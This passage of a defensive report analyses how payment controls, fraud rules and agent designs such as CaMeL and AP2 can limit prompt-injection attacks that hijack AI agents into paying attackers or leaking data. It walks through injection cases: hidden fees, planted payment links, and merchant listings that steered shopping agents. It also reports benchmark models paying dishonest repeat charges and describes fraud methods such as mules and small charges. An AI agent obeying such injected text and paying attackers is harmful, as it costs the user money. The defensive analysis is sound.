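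The software results have different problems. A Latvian bank that served several of the programs was caught up in a banking crisis around the time the complaints began, so some sellers would have needed a new bank anyway. Some programs had also learned to recognize test buyers. If they turned away the researchers but kept serving real customers, the table would wrongly show them as unable to take payments.

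### Why the pirated-software trade collapsed

Sellers' own messages are better evidence about pirated software sales than the 16 accounts are. In late November 2011, an affiliate program called OEMPay told its spammers that its bank had stopped working and that it was closing until it found another. One forum member wrote that "The sun is setting on the OEM era", using the trade's name for pirated brand-name software, and wrote a week later that all the OEM programs had closed.

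A single software company had caused most of this. Savage, who worked on both studies, told Krebs on Security that the company had gone after every seller, not only over its own products, and had complained about each new account they opened. A bank that took on one of these sellers could expect another complaint almost immediately, so even banks that specialized in risky merchants had no reason to accept the business. If the company had complained about only half of the sellers, spammers could have sent their customers to the other half.

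Two programs survived because the banks let them continue after they removed that company's products from their shops. Only a brand's owner could complain of infringement, and the other software companies whose products the programs sold did not pursue them in the same way.

The pharmacy trade was larger and more profitable, and the complaints covered it less thoroughly. PharmCash, a medium-sized program, lost its accounts at banks in Mauritius and Georgia. It opened new accounts at the same two banks, lost those too after another round of complaints, and then moved to two banks in China.

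Blocking payments still hurt the programs. In a comment under the Krebs article, Savage put their net revenue at only 10–20% of gross, so forfeiting a 10% holdback could wipe out half or more of their net revenue for the months it covered. The top 10% of a program's spammers brought in 75–85% of its revenue, and they would leave for another program if payments became unreliable. Savage considered two pharmacy programs basically shut down, and the fees that banks charged online pharmacies for new accounts had roughly doubled.

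### How sellers kept getting paid

A complaint requires a test purchase, so sellers tried to keep test buyers out. Fourteen pharmacy programs telephoned McCoy and colleagues to confirm orders. Others asked for a scan of a driver's license or a prescription, or refused cards from certain banks. Some served only existing customers, who had accounted for about 30% of one trade's sales in an earlier study. These checks also drove away real buyers. After one program began requiring photo identification, a spammer reported that only about 10% of his orders went through.

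By 2016, sellers could get buyer screening as a service. In the talk *Bullet-Proof Credit Card Processing*, McCoy (2016) described companies that process payments for sellers of counterfeit electronics and luxury goods. These companies use ordinary fraud-detection software and share blacklists of suspected test buyers with one another. McCoy called the trade in counterfeit goods "thriving", so five years of complaints had not ended it.

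Sellers also lied to the banks. In 2010 nearly 90% of the pharmacy purchases had the correct code for the merchant's line of business. Visa then singled out the pharmacy codes for closer attention, and almost half of the purchases in the last eight months of the study had a false code, such as the one for grocery stores. In the final two months the share was closer to 70%. Some sellers ran their payments through another company's account. One software program used the account of a Spanish car rental agency. Both practices were riskier because they break the rules whatever the seller offers. Anyone could report them, and many banks closed such accounts as soon as they found out.

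Sometimes people inside the payment industry help fraudsters. Eurojust (2025), the EU agency for cooperation between prosecutors, announced 18 arrests in a fraud case worth at least €300 million. The suspects allegedly created fake subscriptions to dating, pornography and streaming sites and charged them to stolen card numbers between 2016 and 2021. They kept the monthly charges below €50 and gave them obscure descriptions so victims wouldn't become suspicious. Investigators believe executives and compliance officers at four German payment companies processed the money in return for fees. An attacker who takes $3 or $4 from each agent could use the same method, and such small charges would be even easier to miss.

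Card networks have also had mixed success in enforcing their own rules. Visa (2025) says it has worked with banks and police to dismantle more than 25,000 scam merchants, but that count doesn't show how many of the people behind them came back. *Two-Card Monte*, a BuzzFeed News investigation, found that Visa and Mastercard rarely shut down companies accused of defrauding customers. Part of the reason, according to the Nilson Report's *How Criminal Merchants Launder Card Payments*, is that small payment processors have often tolerated merchants with many chargebacks in return for much higher fees.

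Sellers who could no longer accept cards tried PayPal, Western Union, transfers from checking accounts, cash on delivery and Bitcoin. None of these replaced cards for ordinary customers. Savage wrote that sales fell by about 90% because American buyers wouldn't use an unfamiliar payment method for pills or software they could do without.

### PayPal and attacks for hire

A "booter" is a website that floods a target with traffic until it goes offline. Customers typically pay $10–300 a month for unlimited attacks, often against people they are playing video games with. In 2014, Karami, Park and McCoy monitored booters' PayPal accounts for about six weeks and then began reporting them to PayPal (*Stress Testing the Booters*, 2015). PayPal investigated the accounts and froze those that broke its rules, along with others it found itself.

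After the reports began, the 23 booters' PayPal accounts lasted an average of 3.1 days, down from 7.8. The share of time that the booters couldn't take PayPal rose from 20% to 63%. Seven of the sites closed, and most of the others added Bitcoin or another form of payment.

The share of booters able to take PayPal fell from 70–80% to about 50% within a day or two of the first reports, and then to as little as 10%. Karami and colleagues had no comparison group, and they had chosen booters that could take PayPal at least half the time in the first six weeks. A group chosen for early success will usually do somewhat worse later, but selection can't explain such a sudden drop. The study did not measure whether the number of attacks also fell.

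Attack-for-hire sellers, or booters, depended on PayPal partly because they were small. The booter Asylum Stresser took in about $2,100 a month, 99.4% of it through PayPal. A dedicated card account had cost online pharmacies and other large sellers $25,000–50,000 in upfront costs, fees and possible fines, equal to one to two years of Asylum's revenue.

Bitcoin was a poor substitute for PayPal. Lizard Stresser accepted only Bitcoin, and fewer than 2% of the people who registered on its site bought a subscription. At two booters that took PayPal at least some of the time, 15% and 23% did. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Lizard Stresser's owners had made the news by attacking the PlayStation and Xbox networks, and many people may have registered out of curiosity. However, 42 of Lizard Stresser's 225 support requests came from people who wanted to pay with PayPal.

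The booters made their accounts harder to report. Some sent customers to PayPal through an intermediate website, so that PayPal couldn't see where the customers had come from. Others removed the payment button and asked customers to write to them first. One booter went through 22 new accounts, which lasted less than two days on average, and largely avoided long interruptions. Defenders therefore had to keep watching the sites and reporting new accounts.

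Interruptions of this size could be enough to make a business with thin margins unprofitable. The share of time that the booters could accept PayPal fell by more than half, from 80% to 37%. The mass attacker described earlier makes a $5,000 profit on $15,000 in revenue. If he could be paid only through PayPal and lost the same share of his revenue, he would take in about $6,900 and lose about $3,100.

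### Lawful sellers who lose their accounts

A payment company can misjudge a merchant, or refuse a whole trade because some of its members cause trouble. *Shut Up and Take My Money!* (Beebe, 2022) describes how this affects people who legally sell sexual services or products. In 2003, PayPal stopped processing payments for adult content, including legal content, citing fraud. By some industry estimates, up to 4% of payments to adult businesses end in a chargeback, compared with less than 1% for low-risk merchants.

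That difference is real, but at least 96% of payments are still undisputed. A provider such as PayPal gets low rates from its acquiring bank by guaranteeing that its payments are low-risk, so it has little reason to examine each adult business separately. According to Beebe, PayPal has frozen accounts over sales of corsets and tickets to erotic art events. Large companies can pay a high-risk specialist to handle their payments, but that is usually too expensive for someone working alone.

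In December 2020, Visa and Mastercard stopped processing payments on Pornhub after accusations that the site hosted videos of sexual abuse. Pornhub switched to cryptocurrency. Performers who sold their own videos through the site lost much of their income, although the site had already verified all the content for sale. Beebe says that up to 250,000 of them lost thousands of dollars a month. That is hard to believe as an average, since even $1,000 each would total $250 million a month. But the block clearly hurt people who were not accused of uploading the abuse.

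Payment intervention against agent hijacking could cause similar harm. An honest developer who sells $3 software licenses to agents would receive many small payments from customers who never saw his site, which is also how the fake license scheme was supposed to work. A provider that can't easily tell the two apart may refuse all such businesses.

### Willing buyers and hijacked agents

Cutting off card payments hurt spammers so much because their customers paid voluntarily. GlavMed, a large pharmacy program, received 96% of its revenue through Visa, Mastercard and American Express. When a program lost its card account, most buyers gave up rather than learn to use Bitcoin. The exceptions Savage noted were ransomware victims, who are frightened enough to use an unfamiliar payment method, and people looking for drugs such as oxycodone, who want them badly enough to do so.

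A hijacked agent may be a third exception, since it doesn't have to get used to a new way of paying. An injection can tell it to use whatever payment method it has. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*, the $5,000 PayPal request found on live websites targeted agents with payment tools or saved payment credentials. The seller of the fake $3 license accepted ether or a card through Stripe.

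The mass attacker takes $50 from each of 500 agents. How much he would lose if Stripe closed his account depends on which means of payment the agents hold. If he had only a cryptocurrency wallet left, he would keep 80% of the payments made to it, more than the 60% he kept before, because nobody can reverse them.

| Agents that can also pay in cryptocurrency | Revenue he keeps | Profit after $10,000 in costs |
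|---|---|---|
| 50 of 500 | $2,000 | −$8,000 |
| 250 of 500 | $10,000 | $0 |
| 400 of 500 | $16,000 | $6,000 |

If only one agent in ten has a cryptocurrency wallet, closing the attacker's card account works about as well as it did against spam. If four in five have one, the attacker earns more than he did with cards. Developers and users can keep much of the benefit of blocking payments by not giving agents payment methods they don't need. If an agent has to ask its user before sending cryptocurrency, the attacker again needs a person who is willing to pay.

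Hijacked payments are easier to challenge than most spam sales were. People who ordered pills from spam usually received pills and had little reason to dispute the charge. Dana never wanted a compatibility check, so if she notices the $4 charge she can ask her bank for a refund, and too many chargebacks will put the attacker's account at risk. The payment itself is fraudulent, so no one has to wait for a brand owner to complain.

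Defenders can also often identify the payee without buying anything. The agent needs a destination for the money, so the injection may contain a payment link or a wallet address. Unit 42 published two Stripe links and a PayPal address from the injections it found, and Zscaler published the address of the ether wallet. Anyone scanning web pages for injections could send such links to the payment company. Counterfeit sellers developed ways to recognize test buyers, but these don't help an attacker whose payment details are already on the page.

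An attacker can respond by leaving the payee out of the injection and sending agents to a checkout page with an ordinary card form. Defenders then need a test purchase again to learn which bank handles the payments. The attacker could also show the payment link only to visitors that behave like real agents, or create a new link for each agent. But if all the links lead to one Stripe account, Stripe can still disable them all at once.

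A payment link in an injection doesn't prove that the link's owner wrote the injection. If Stripe automatically closed every account that appeared in one, a dishonest shop owner could put a competitor's link in hidden text and wait for someone to report it. Stripe would have to look for other evidence first, such as whether the account holder controls the page or has received disputed payments from agents. Those checks take time, and the attacker can keep collecting money until Stripe freezes the account.

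## How stolen money is moved, frozen and refunded

Theft from bank accounts is a closer comparison to agent hijacking than the sale of spam goods, because people who ordered pills from spam had decided to pay and the user of a hijacked agent hasn't. Banks distinguish unauthorised fraud, in which a thief uses someone else's card or password to make a payment, from authorised push payment (APP) fraud, in which someone deceives the account holder into making the payment herself. A hijacked agent falls between the two. It pays with the user's genuine access, as in APP fraud, but she may not know about the payment, as in unauthorised fraud.

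Both kinds are common in the UK, which publishes unusually detailed figures. UK Finance, the banks' trade association, reports in its *Annual Fraud Report 2026* that thieves took £703.4 million through unauthorised fraud and £576.4 million through APP fraud in 2025.

### From the victim's account to the thief

Suppose Dana has given her agent access to her bank account, and a web page planted by a thief gets it to transfer $9,000. The thief has the money sent to a money mule, a person who receives stolen money and passes it on, because if it went to his own account, the bank could take it back and the police could find him. This mule, Tom, answered an advertisement for work-at-home "payment processing". He keeps $900 as commission and sends the thief the other $8,100 through Western Union.

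| | Before anyone notices | After the bank reverses the transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Dana | −$9,000 | $0 |
| Tom | +$900 | −$8,100 |
| Thief | +$8,100 | +$8,100 |

Dana's bank can hold the payment before it leaves, and Tom's bank can freeze it while it is in his account. Once Tom has sent the cash, neither bank can get it back from the thief. They can only take $9,000 from Tom, and if he doesn't have it, one of the banks bears the loss.

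### Why stolen passwords may be worth little

*Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) argues that thieves have far more stolen passwords than they can use. The argument starts from a US rule that limits a consumer's loss from unauthorised transfers to $50, and most banks refund even that. If a password were enough to send money irreversibly and without a trace, any customer could send her savings to a secret second account, report a theft and collect a refund. Banks couldn't survive that, so Florêncio and Herley infer that banks can reverse the transfers a password allows. Irreversible payments require more than a password. Western Union, for example, asks the sender to appear in person, show identification and sign.

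A thief needs a mule to turn a reversible payment into an irreversible one, and mules are harder to recruit than passwords are to steal. One network of infected computers captured 8,310 bank logins in ten days, or about 303,000 a year at that rate. The journalist Brian Krebs, who had interviewed more than 150 mules, found that most of them handled a single transfer, so using a year's worth of logins would have taken roughly 300,000 mules. Cisco, a network equipment company, estimated that there could be as many as 10,000 stolen logins for each available mule.

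The argument amounts to a simple limit:

number of thefts = the smaller of L and m × k

Here L is the number of usable logins, m is the number of mules and k is the number of transfers each mule can handle before a bank freezes the mule's account. With 300,000 logins and 3,000 single-use mules, thieves can carry out 3,000 thefts. Halving the number of mules would halve the thefts, but halving the number of logins would not reduce them.

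The same limit could apply to hijacked agents. The profit equation assumed that an attacker collects from every agent that obeys and can pay. Suppose 500 such agents could each transfer $2,000, but the attacker's mules can handle only 50 transfers. If a developer halves p, the attacker still has 250 agents, five times as many as he can use. Hardening would reduce his income only if it cut p by more than 90%, while closing half of his mule accounts would halve his income immediately.

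Mules limit small thefts less than large ones, because one account can receive many $50 payments before anyone complains. In an example from Florêncio and Herley, a thief who takes $10 at a time from one victim has an even chance of reaching $10,000 only if the victim has less than a 0.07% chance of noticing each withdrawal. The same figure applies to 1,000 agents that each send $10 to one mule, if a single complaint is enough to freeze the account. But a bank may wait for several complaints, and users may overlook a $10 payment among dozens their agents have made.

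### How well the argument holds up

Florêncio and Herley list five thefts from American organizations in which banks blocked or reversed about $4.0 million of the $5.0 million stolen. This supports the claim that emptying an account is hard, although the thieves kept about $1 million. The low prices of stolen logins are weaker evidence. One seller asked $500 for logins to accounts supposedly containing $10 million, which would make little sense if he could empty them himself. But Florêncio and Herley warn that many such offers are dishonest and that nobody had documented a completed sale.

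They limit their conclusions to US consumers, since small businesses don't have the same right to a refund. They are also more cautious in the abstract of the magazine version, *Is Everything We Know About Password Stealing Wrong?*, where they write that the argument "suggests" that thieves really rob the mules. The earlier version said "We demonstrate".

Recent British figures support the idea that more account break-ins don't necessarily bring more money. Thefts through online, mobile and telephone banking rose 11% in 2025, but losses fell 27% to £104.4 million. *UK Fraud Cases Hit Record High* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that organizations filed over 220,000 cases with the National Fraud Database in the first half of 2026, a record for that period, and that account takeover and identity fraud drove the increase. Unauthorised losses at banks fell 2% over the same six months, according to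 Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026). These last two sources cover different types of fraud, so the comparison is only suggestive.

However, mules don't seem very scarce in the UK. Deceived customers made 519,433 payments in 2025, 21% more than the year before, and fraudsters found accounts to receive all of them. Banks disrupted 12,438 mules that year, one for every 42 payments. Some of the receiving accounts probably belonged to the fraudsters. Still, an attacker who needs more accounts can apparently find them, so m isn't fixed.

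### Making banks pay when customers are deceived

On 7 October 2024, the UK's Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) began requiring banks to refund most victims of APP fraud. The rules apply to individuals, very small businesses and charities that make domestic transfers. The victim's bank refunds up to £85,000, and the receiving bank contributes half. The PSR originally planned a limit of £415,000 but lowered it after some in the banking industry raised concerns, according to Which?'s *How scam refund rules are reducing fraud*.

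The receiving bank's half of the refund affects mule accounts most. Previously, a bank that let a mule open an account usually paid nothing when stolen money arrived in it. Now the bank may have to pay £5,000 when it receives £10,000 in scam payments, so it has a reason to refuse suspicious customers and watch incoming transfers.

PSR (2026) reports that customers made about 438,300 claims in the first 18 months, of which 301,500 qualified. Banks refunded £316 million, or 88% of the money in the qualifying claims, and rejected 3% of claims because the customer hadn't taken enough care.

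Most of the money refunded to victims comes from banks rather than from thieves. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the regulator commissioned, found that victims' banks recovered 16% of the value of qualifying claims. For every £100 stolen in those claims, victims got back about £88, of which roughly £72 was the banks' own money. The thieves and their mules kept about £84. The rules therefore reduce thieves' income only if they make banks stop more of the payments.

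The rules may have reduced losses to scams. Frontier Economics compared the first year under the rules with April to December 2023, before the regulator had published the final version. The value of domestic transfers lost to scams was 21% lower under the rules, a reduction of £73 million a year. The number of scam payments fell from about 39,600 a month to 34,700, though it rose again in the spring and summer of 2025 as fraudsters carried out more low-value scams.

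UK Finance's totals seem to contradict this. APP losses rose 19% in 2025, to £576.4 million, and cases rose 7%, to 248,070. In the first half of 2026, losses rose another 22% from a year earlier, to £316 million, and cases rose 25%, to 138,345. Victims got back 65% of the money.

Much of the disagreement arises because Frontier Economics counted each scam when the victim paid, while UK Finance counts it when the bank closes the case. Victims of fake investments may take 18 months on average to report them, so many of the cases closed in 2025 began before the refund rules took effect. Excluding investment scams, UK Finance's total barely changed, from about £352 million in 2023 to £355 million in 2025. Its total also includes payments abroad, which the rules don't cover.

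The dates probably don't explain the whole increase in 2026. About 69% of those cases were purchase scams, in which someone pays for goods that never arrive, and most buyers would notice fairly soon. Fraudsters may have adapted since September 2025, when Frontier Economics' data end.

### What else changed

The rules took effect for every British bank at the same time, so there is no comparison group. The best evidence that they helped is the difference between banks. The five banks that had received the most scam money as a share of incoming transfers cut that share by 52–94%. The five with the lowest shares cut theirs by at most 23%, and some didn't cut it at all. The rules may not explain all of this difference, because very high shares often fall somewhat on their own and the worst banks had the most room to improve. But one bank called the new liability "the main driver behind the investment"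 in its fraud controls, and others gave similar accounts.

Other changes happened at about the same time. More banks introduced payee-name checks in October 2023 and October 2024, although the largest banking groups had used them since 2020. At the end of October 2024, new regulations let banks delay suspicious payments for longer. Banks also had other reasons to improve their controls, such as keeping customers' trust.

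Some fraud also moved to payments the rules don't cover. Losses from personal transfers abroad rose from about £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. Scam payments to cryptocurrency exchanges rose from roughly £59 million to £153 million, though that growth started before the final rules came out. Frontier Economics couldn't determine how much of either increase the rules caused.

Prevention and administration cost banks an extra £44–56 million a year, or 60–77 pence for every £1 fall in scams. The fall may be worth that cost to society but still be too small to make thieves quit. A 21% cut in revenue would reduce the mass attacker's profit from $5,000 to $1,850, and he would probably continue. If every bank cut scam payments by at least 52%, as the worst five did, he would lose money.

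The British rules also test the first step in Florêncio and Herley's argument. British banks now refund payments that they mostly can't recover, so a customer could send money to a friend and claim to be a victim. Banks rejected only 0.5% of claims by value on these grounds. Some banks suspect that such cheating has increased but can't prove it, and only 24% of consumers in a January 2025 survey knew about the refunds. So far, banks seem able to refund irreversible transfers without widespread fraud by customers, so a refund guarantee doesn't prove that banks can take money back from thieves.

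Under the new rules, banks refunded between 21% and 94% of APP losses, partly because they differed in how they recorded claims and judged customers' carelessness. The regulator, the PSR, plans to consult before the end of 2026 on making refunds more consistent.

### Name checks and payment delays

A payee-name check compares the name the payer entered with the name on the receiving account and warns the payer if they don't match. This helps when a fraudster replaces a real company's account number with his own. UK Finance groups this fraud with impersonation scams as "malicious redirection". The group's share of authorised push payment (APP) losses fell from over half in 2020 to just under a quarter in 2025, when most scam types in the group had their lowest losses since 2020.

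Name checks don't help when a fraudster persuades the victim to pay an account in the fraudster's own name. Losses from purchase, investment, romance and advance-fee scams rose 35% in 2025, to £437 million. Better name checks may have pushed some fraudsters toward these scams, but the figures don't separate that effect from the general growth of online fraud.

If a planted invoice gives an agent a mule's account number for a company's regular supplier, a name check will reveal the mismatch. But if Dana's agent pays $4 to "Filter Compatibility Services" and the account has that name, the check will find nothing wrong. An attacker can also use an injection to tell the agent that the supplier has a new billing name, so the software should compare the account's name with one the user approved before the agent read the page. It should block the payment if the names differ, because a hijacked agent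 may ignore a warning.

A delay gives the user time to notice the payment and the banks time to examine it, but it also slows honest customers' payments. After the refund rules began, scams accounted for about £116 of every £1 million in domestic transfers, so a bank that delayed every transfer would hold up about £8,600 for each £1 of fraud. Banks instead delay payments that look suspicious based on the customer's usual behavior and information about the receiving account.

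Delaying only the first payment to a new recipient would be less disruptive than delaying every payment, and a day's delay hardly matters for a purchase like a water filter. But a patient attacker could get around this by starting with a small, harmless purchase and taking more later. Romance fraudsters already do something similar. They take an average of 9.7 payments from each victim, usually starting with small ones.

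### Cryptocurrency, tracing and freezing

A thief who takes cryptocurrency doesn't need a mule to receive it, because he can create a new wallet in seconds, for free, without identifying himself. Florêncio and Herley argue that a bank password doesn't allow irreversible payments, but an agent with a cryptocurrency wallet can make them.

The thief may still need an exchange to convert the stolen cryptocurrency into ordinary money. Bitcoin and ether transfers are public, so investigators can follow them from wallet to wallet, often to an exchange. If the exchange has checked its customers' identities, it can freeze the account and give the owner's name to the police. To avoid being identified, the thief needs an account in someone else's name or an exchange that doesn't check identities. Tracing does little against a thief who keeps the cryptocurrency or can spend it directly.

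Stablecoins are easier to freeze. A stablecoin is a token that its issuer promises to redeem for a fixed amount, usually one dollar. Tether and Circle, which issue the two largest, can block an address from moving their tokens. They usually wait for a request from police or a court, while a thief can exchange stablecoins for ether within minutes. A single $50 theft is unlikely to prompt such a request, but investigators could combine hundreds of payments to one wallet into a single case. The seller of the fake $3 software license avoided the risk of a freeze by asking for ether, which has no issuer that could block it.

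Governments can also sanction exchanges that launder money, and closing one can disrupt many thieves at once. The US Treasury sanctioned Garantex, an exchange popular with Russian criminals, in April 2022, but it kept operating for almost three more years. In March 2025, Tether froze about $28 million in Garantex's wallets and police seized its websites. Garantex then stopped trading, but a successor called Grinex soon took over many of its customers, and the Treasury sanctioned Grinex that August.

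### Lower income without fewer attacks

Attacks can continue even as the income from them falls, as happened with ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, estimated that victims paid about $1.25 billion in 2023 and $814 million in 2024, a drop of 35%. Ransomware gangs named more victims on their websites in 2024 than in any earlier year. Gangs exaggerate, so those lists aren't a reliable count of attacks, but nothing in them suggests that attacks fell along with payments. Ransomware apparently remained profitable enough for gangs to continue.

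British card fraud shows a similar pattern over a longer period. Between 2016 and 2025, annual cases more than doubled, from 1.8 million to 3.8 million, while annual losses fell 4%, to £594.9 million. UK Finance says security measures such as one-time codes have reduced the average loss per case. Criminals have apparently made up for smaller thefts by committing more of them. This trend may not last, since cases of unauthorised fraud of all kinds, most of which involve cards, fell 17% in the first half of 2026.

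Agent hijackers could also shift to many small thefts if banks reliably stopped large payments but let small ones through. One page can reach many agents, so increasing the number of thefts takes a hijacker less extra work than it takes a fraudster who has to deceive each cardholder. Total losses might stay level while many more users had to spend time getting their money back.

### Cards, bank transfers and stablecoins

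How much of this applies to a hijacked agent depends on how it pays.

| | Card | Bank transfer | Stablecoin |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker needs to get paid | a merchant account | a bank account, often a mule's | a free wallet |
| When defenders can stop or recover the money | before settlement, or later through a disputed charge | before it leaves, or while it is still in a receiving account | while the tokens are in an address the issuer can block |
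| Who bears an unrecovered loss | usually a bank or the merchant | in covered UK scams, mostly the two banks | usually the user |

The card results should carry over well to agents, because a merchant needs an acquiring bank whether a person or an agent enters the card number. The main difficulty is that a hijacked agent's payment may look normal to the bank, since the agent uses the right card, on the user's own device, for a purchase similar to others it has made. The user may be the only one who could notice a small fraudulent charge, and she delegated her shopping so that she wouldn't have to think about it.

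For bank transfers, the most useful British result is the fall in scam payments at the worst receiving banks. Those banks looked for suspicious accounts, which an attacker needs whether he fools people or models. Payments from hijacked agents may even be easier to spot. If one planted page causes 200 agents to pay the same new account in an afternoon, the receiving bank will see a pattern that slower, individual scams don't produce. The attacker can avoid this by spreading the payments over more accounts, but he needs more money mules to do so.

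It is less clear whether the refund rules would cover Dana. They apply when someone deceives a consumer into authorizing a payment, but here the attacker deceived her agent. A bank could treat the transfer as unauthorized, in which case other refund rules might apply, or it could argue that she authorized everything her agent did. If banks had to refund such payments, they would have a reason to detect hijacked agents, but users might become less careful about what they let agents do. There is no sign in the British figures that refunds made people less careful, but most people didn't know about them.

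Some British customers already let software make transfers for them within agreed limits, under a standing permission called a variable recurring payment. Open Banking (2026) reports less fraud in these payments than in single transfers started through outside apps. That is encouraging for agents that pay by bank transfer, but customers have mostly used these permissions to move money between their own accounts, where thieves have little to gain.

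The British results apply least to stablecoins. A stablecoin transfer has no receiving bank to share the loss, and the UK refund rules exclude payments to cryptocurrency exchanges. Freezing works only if someone reports the theft and the issuer acts before the attacker exchanges the tokens.

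## Limiting what a hijacked agent can pay or send

Banks and stablecoin issuers can stop a payment only after the agent has started it. Users and developers can act earlier by limiting what the agent can pay or send. These limits reduce what an attacker gains from fooling the model, though the model is still as easy to fool as before.

| Control | Term of the profit equation it lowers | Legitimate work it blocks |
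|---|---|---|
| Spending cap | v, the value taken from each agent | purchases above the cap |
| Approved payees | a, the share of obedient agents able to pay the attacker | buying from a new shop |
| Single-use card | v, because the number works only once | subscriptions, orders charged in several parts |
| Delay before payment | s, the share the attacker keeps | urgent purchases, such as concert tickets |
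| User confirmation | a, because the agent can't pay alone | anything the agent does while the user is away |
| Separating private data from outside contact | a, for data theft | answering email from the user's own files |

In the mass attack described earlier, 500 agents pay $50 each. With a $20 cap, the attacker keeps $6,000 and loses $4,000 after costs. But the cap has to cover a long enough period, because if it allows $20 a day and nobody notices for three days, the attacker can take $60 from each agent. The cap also doesn't stop the fake $3 license, because that charge is below $20.

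Caps work well against large thefts. The targeted attacker hoped to take $2 million from a company's agent and keep 30%. If the company allowed its agent to pay at most $100,000 in total to any new recipient, he could keep only $30,000. He spent $50,000 on preparation, so he would lose money however many times he tried.

A payee list stops even a $3 theft, unless the attacker sells through a marketplace that is already on the list. A single-use card doesn't prevent the first charge, but if Dana's agent uses it to pay for the fake compatibility check, the order for the filter will fail and she will probably find out why.

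Asking users to confirm payments makes the mass attack unprofitable if they reject more than a third of the fraudulent charges, but they may not, since users soon stop reading such requests. An alert protects them even less. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026), which examined posts by users of the agent OpenClaw, points out that an alert arrives after the agent has spent the money. It recommends a spending limit that the agent can't exceed.

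Data theft requires an agent that can both read private data and send it to the attacker. The malicious calendar invitation that Proofpoint found for sale depended on both abilities. A developer could split them between two agents, one that reads the user's files without internet access and one that browses the web without access to the files, but then neither could compare an insurance offer on the web with the user's medical bills. Blocking email alone is not enough, because an agent can also leak a secret in a search query or in the web address of a page it opens.

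Ordinary software can also catch some dishonest charges. *Agent Money Benchmark* (2026) tested how models handle purchases, including 26 tasks with dishonest sellers. GPT-6 Astra passed all 26, while the related GPT-6 Luna passed only two. When sellers asked for a second payment for data the agent already had, Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine times and Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid all nine times. Of the 141 scams the benchmark recorded, 112 were repeat charges or prices above the listed price. A program could catch both by comparing each request with past receipts and the listed price, whichever model the user has chosen. It would not catch the compatibility check, because that is a new charge at its advertised price.

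### CaMeL

CaMeL, a design that researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich introduced in 2025, checks every action an agent takes against fixed rules. It divides the work between two language models. The first receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. The second reads web pages and other outside text, but it can't take any action and only fills in values the program needs, such as a price. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each value came from and enforces the rules.

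For Dana's filter, the program might search for the refrigerator's model number, ask the second model for the part number, price and seller on a page, check that the price is under $60 and place one order. Hidden text on the page can't add a $4 fee, because the program has no step for paying one. This design lowers a, because the model that reads the attacker's text can't make payments. A rule could also require Dana's approval whenever the payee's name comes from a web page.

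The text can still make the second model return wrong values, such as an incorrect part number or the attacker's overpriced shop as the best place to buy. CaMeL is therefore much better at preventing control-flow hijacking, in which the agent leaves its task, than outcome manipulation, in which it completes the task badly.

The design also reduces how many tasks the agent completes. The CaMeL researchers tested it on *AgentDojo* (2024), a benchmark with 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its protections on, compared with 84% for an agent without them.

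CaMeL probably loses more performance on the open web, because its first model has to write a program that handles a tool's output before seeing any of it. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extended the design to several cooperating agents and found that they needed a description of each tool's output format to do reasonably well. The paper calls writing these descriptions a modest, one-time job, which is true for a company's calendar or database, but nobody can describe every shop's website in advance. Another team adapted CaMeL in 2026 to agents that operate a computer through its screen, with the first model planning for every situation beforehand. Their version kept at most 57% of the leading models' performance.

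### A purchase under AP2

Payment companies can enforce limits too. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google published in September 2025, uses digitally signed permissions called mandates. In AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the user either approves a finished cart or sets conditions in advance and lets the agent buy on its own. Dana might choose the second option if she wants her agent to order the filter while she is at work.

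1. The agent drafts two mandates. The checkout mandate lists acceptable filters and can also list acceptable shops. The payment mandate can limit the amount, the payees and the cards the agent may use.
2. A screen that no AI model controls shows Dana these terms. She approves them, for example with her fingerprint, and the software behind the screen signs them. The mandates include the agent's public key, so another agent can't use them.
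3. The agent chooses a filter, and the shop returns a signed checkout with the item and price.
4. The agent signs final versions of both mandates. These contain a hash of the checkout, a code that would no longer match if anyone changed the item or price.
5. The credential provider, the company that supplies Dana's card details, checks the signatures and compares the payment with her limits. The card network may do the same. The provider then issues a payment token for this purchase.
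6. The shop checks that the final mandate matches its checkout and meets Dana's conditions. Its payment processor checks that the token belongs to the same purchase.
7. The shop and its processor return signed receipts, which Dana can use as evidence in a dispute.

The checks have to run in ordinary code, even if a company uses AI for other parts of the sale. If Dana is present, she skips the advance conditions and approves the final cart herself.

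The $4 fee would fail at step 5 if Dana had listed the permitted payees and the attacker wasn't among them. But AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* makes the payee list optional. If she hasn't provided one, the credential provider has no obvious reason to refuse $4, which is well below her $60 limit. The list of acceptable filters doesn't stop the payment either, because the attacker's shop is responsible for checking it. That list would still help Dana in a dispute, since it doesn't include a compatibility check.

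### What a signature cannot show

A signature proves that Dana approved the terms, but not that the agent had good reasons for proposing them. If the agent reads the attacker's page before it drafts the mandates, it may suggest his shop as an approved payee. Dana might accept, since she doesn't know which shops sell the part. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026), which tested injections against an AP2 shopping agent, says signed mandates strongly protect what the agent executes but don't protect how it decides. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026) notes that catalog data, tool results and messages can influence a purchase without appearing in the signed record.

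AP2's designers call preventing prompt injection "infeasible" in their security document and rely on the limits in the mandates to contain the damage, according to Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*. But the three researchers found that AP2's sample agent for purchases with the user present sets no limits, so developers who start from that sample have to add them.

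The tests also covered three kinds of text that a dishonest merchant could put in a product listing. Most of the tests used the small Gemini models that AP2's sample agents run on by default.

| What the text does | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Instructs the agent to look up another customer's payment methods | 90% |
| Instructs the agent to build a cart that differs from what the user saw | 56% |
| Makes a factual claim that favors a more expensive product | 73.3% |

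A factual claim, which might be about stock or which product replaced another, is the hardest attack to defend against because it contains no instruction that a model could be trained to ignore. It worked on all seventeen Google models in the study. It succeeded only 1.2% of the time against one model from another company, so training can probably reduce the problem, but users can't check whether a model has had that training.

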